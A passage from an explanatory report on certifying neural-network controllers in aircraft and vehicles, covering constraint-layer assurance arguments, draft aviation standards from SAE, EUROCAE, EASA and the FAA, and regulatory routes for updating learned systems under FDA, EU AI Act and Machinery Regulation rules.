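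where C stands for verified properties of the controller, V for verified properties of the vehicle, and P for the safety properties that the whole system needs. The symbol ∴ means "therefore", but in the sense that the evidence makes P credible, not that it proves P. With a constraint layer, the reasoning becomes

C′ ∧ R ∧ V′ ∴ P.

R stands for verified properties of the layer, and C′ and V′ are simpler requirements on the controller and the vehicle. On the delivery vehicle, C′ might require the network to send its commands in the right units and only through the layer, but it would not require the network to brake in time.

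Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that are impractical to meet by verifying a complex network directly. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions. For these two criteria, they wrote an assurance argument, a tree of claims in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence.

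The main claim is that the commands reaching the aircraft keep it within its safety constraints even when the network proposes an unsafe command. The engineers must therefore show that every command passes through the layer and that the layer releases only commands that satisfy the constraints. The second claim holds only if the algorithm finishes in time, each constraint has a correct barrier function, and it is possible to satisfy all the barrier functions at once. The delivery vehicle would have failed the last condition when its distance rule required braking that its fragile cargo ruled out.

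The evidence for the barrier functions alone includes a constraint specification that the responsible authority has signed, reviewed models of the aircraft and its environment, documented delays, and simulations of extreme cases. The full argument needs 51 pieces of evidence. Rowanhill and colleagues list 11 proofs and mathematical analyses, 13 items about simulation inputs and results, and six reviews by experts. Only one item falls under performance analysis and testing. (The categories in their list add up to 55, so some items may count twice.)

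Rowanhill and colleagues consider the argument applicable to 15.2.3 without limitation, but it meets 14.3.3 only for hazards that the layer's constraints prevent. For the braking layer, these would include hitting a stationary obstacle ahead but would not include stopping on a level crossing. The argument also leaves out several important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour. It concerns an abstract design, and they don't report that any authority has accepted it for an aircraft.

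Its main benefit is that reviewers can see what each piece of evidence is for. If an expert rejects the assumed limit on wind, reviewers can trace which barrier functions depend on it and which claims no longer hold. If the developers retrain the network, they must recheck C′, but the evidence for the barrier functions remains valid.

### Aviation guidance on learned components

Developers of learned components for aircraft still have no finished standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working on one together since 2019, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Their slides for a meeting with the US regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's official page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft,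 now with a target of 31 December 2026.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only models that do not change in operation. It will also exclude components that need assurance level A or B. A later issue is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, on which EUROCAE also plans a separate report for June 2027.

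The limit to level C rules out a learned controller that could crash an aircraft by itself. But ARP4754, the aviation standard for developing whole systems, allows lower levels for some parts if a catastrophe requires several independent parts to fail. One part can then be at level A and the others at level C. This would suit a Simplex architecture, with the constraint layer at level A and the neural network at level C. The two would have to be independent, which they are not if both rely on the same camera.

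This arrangement may not be available to European developers. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will initially accept no learned components with parts at level A or B, and that it does not allow a reduced level merely because the learned component belongs to a larger system. A developer would have to settle with EASA early in the project whether an independent constraint layer would justify an exception.

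EASA's own rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it says respond to the EU AI Act and should maintain aviation's current level of safety. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. The drone-regulation blog 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* reports that the first proposal excludes systems that learn in operation and those whose failure could be catastrophic.

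EASA is exploring more ambitious uses in a separate series of concept papers. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August. These papers can help a developer prepare an application, but they are guidance without the force of regulation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications instead of a general framework. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of its training data, and test results. The FAA then approved a document stating how such evidence could meet its requirements. Because the network is at level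 D and the pilot can ignore its advice, the agreement is a precedent for what evidence to submit but not for letting a network fly an aircraft.

The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Its first approvals will be for learned AI. A NASA report on the evidence that learned aircraft components need likewise concentrates on static networks trained offline. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, concludes that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning.

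Outside aviation, ISO and IEC designed the technical specification TS 22440 to connect machine learning with functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508. It builds on their 2024 report TR 5469, which classifies AI components partly by how they can affect a safety function. A component belongs in the lowest category if it plays no part in the safety function and isolation and other controls keep it from affecting that function. A neural network behind a well-isolated braking layer should fall in this category. If the network also supplied the layer's distance readings, it would be part of the safety function and need much stronger evidence.

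### Legal rules for systems that change

US medical-device law offers the most developed route for updating a learned system without a new approval each time. Since 2022, it has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with their device. The FDA's guidance for AI software divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the intended modifications, the second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

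If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The changes have to be specific enough to verify, and the device must keep its intended use. The guidance also covers updates that software installs automatically. A similar plan for the delivery vehicle might allow monthly retraining on recordings from the same type of camera, but only if each new network passes a fixed set of tests. Using a new type of camera or driving at night would need a new approval unless the plan already covered it.

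The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, which include many safety components of regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements. For a system that continues to learn in use, a change to its design or performance does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A statement such as "The network will improve with experience" is unlikely to be enough, because an assessor could not tell which changes it permits.

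The Act originally set August 2027 as the date when these duties would apply to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed amendments that would postpone them to August 2028 at the latest. The Act leaves detailed rules for aircraft to aviation law, so EASA is writing its own requirements.

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the requirement covers a network that stays fixed after training.

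The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space and keep records of safety-related decisions and software versions. Under these rules, a braking layer could learn to brake earlier than its fixed rule requires, but it could learn to brake later only if the manufacturer had shown in advance that every rule it might learn was safe.

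| Route | What the developer fixes in advance | What may change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The modifications, the methods for retraining and testing, and the intended use | Anything the authorised plan covers |
| EU AI Act | The changes to the system and its performance | The documented changes, without a new assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The limits of the safety functions and the machine's task and movement space | Only settings and rules that cannot create a hazard |
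| ED-324, first issue (draft) | The trained model | Nothing through learning in operation |

None of these routes allows unrestricted learning in a safety function. Manufacturers therefore have both a legal and a technical reason to keep the constraint layer fixed and let only the main controller learn. If the braking layer performs the whole safety function with a fixed rule, the Machinery Regulation's category for self-evolving safety components probably does not apply to the neural network.

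The AI Act is less clear on this point. As adopted in 2024, it also counts a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The manufacturer would have to argue that a network failure endangers nobody because the layer stops the vehicle. It could support that argument only with evidence about the layer, its sensors and the brakes.
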